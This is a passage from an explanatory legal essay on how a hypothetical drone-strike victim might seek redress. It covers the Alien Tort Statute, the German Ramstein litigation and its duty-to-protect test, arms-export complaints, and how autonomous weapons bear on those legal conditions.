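American courts were once a popular choice because a law from 1789, the Alien Tort Statute, lets foreigners sue for certain violations of international law. The US Supreme Court has since narrowed that law. In 2018 it ruled out claims against foreign companies, and in 2021 it held that ordinary corporate decisions made in the United States were not enough to support a claim when the harm occurred abroad. Courts can also dismiss claims against a weapon's maker because deciding them would require judges to assess foreign policy. In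 2007 an appeals court dismissed a case against Caterpillar, whose bulldozers the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian homes, because the US government had paid for the bulldozers.

### The Ramstein case

D might seem a better defendant, since it has no immunity in its own courts and could have stopped the flights. A German case over an American drone strike tested this idea. The strike, in the Yemeni village of Khashamer in August 2012, killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family, one of them a preacher who had spoken out against al-Qaeda.

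According to GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), the drones flew from Djibouti and their pilots sat in the United States. Signals between the pilots and the drones passed through a satellite relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany. The US military had told the German defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it planned to use the station to control armed drones, and Germany had not objected.

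Relatives sued in both countries. In 2017 an American appeals court refused to hear their case because it would have had to second-guess the executive's decision to attack. In 2019 a German court in Münster ruled partly in their favour and ordered the government to make sure that the United States used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law. A higher court overturned the order in 2020, and on 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the relatives' complaint.

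The court's reasoning was more favourable to people like Karim than the result. Frau and Brunner (2026) explain in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* that the court held Germany has a general responsibility to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even when events take place abroad. This responsibility can become a specific duty that foreigners living abroad can enforce if two conditions are met. Germany must have a sufficient connection to the danger, such as a specific contribution of some weight, and there must be a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life.

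The relatives failed on the second condition. The judges found the American interpretation of the law tenable, including on whom the military could target and how much civilian harm was acceptable. They also gave considerable weight to the German government's legal opinion, provided it was tenable. Frau and Brunner read the judgment as accepting the relay station as a sufficient connection. Völkerrechtsblog, a site about international law, criticizes the court for avoiding properly applying its own standards.

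If D were Germany, Karim could easily show a connection, because the drone took off from D's territory. He would also need evidence of a pattern, since one mistaken attack wouldn't prove a systematic violation. If C had killed a dozen other people who were carrying pipes and still hadn't changed the software, he would have a much better case. Even then, the court would probably let the German government choose how to respond. The government might ask C for assurances or restrict C's use of the base, but wouldn't necessarily have to close it.

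Karim could use the same argument against A's export licence. Völkerrechtsblog's *Arms trade litigation before the German Federal Constitutional Court* describes a complaint that Germany, by licensing arms exports, had breached its duty to protect a man. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court relied on its Ramstein judgment in declining to hear a complaint about arms for Israel. A Dutch appeals court ordered the government in 2024 to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, but the Supreme Court later left the decision to the responsible minister.

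Autonomous weapons could make the Ramstein conditions harder to meet. A drone that chooses its own targets doesn't need a relay station, so a country in Germany's position might no longer contribute anything to the strike. As long as states disagree about how much human control the law requires, a government can also usually find a tenable interpretation that permits what its ally is doing. A treaty with clear limits would therefore help Karim even if C refused to join. If D had joined and the treaty prohibited assistance with banned weapons, as the treaty on cluster munitions does, he could ask D's courts to enforce that prohibition.
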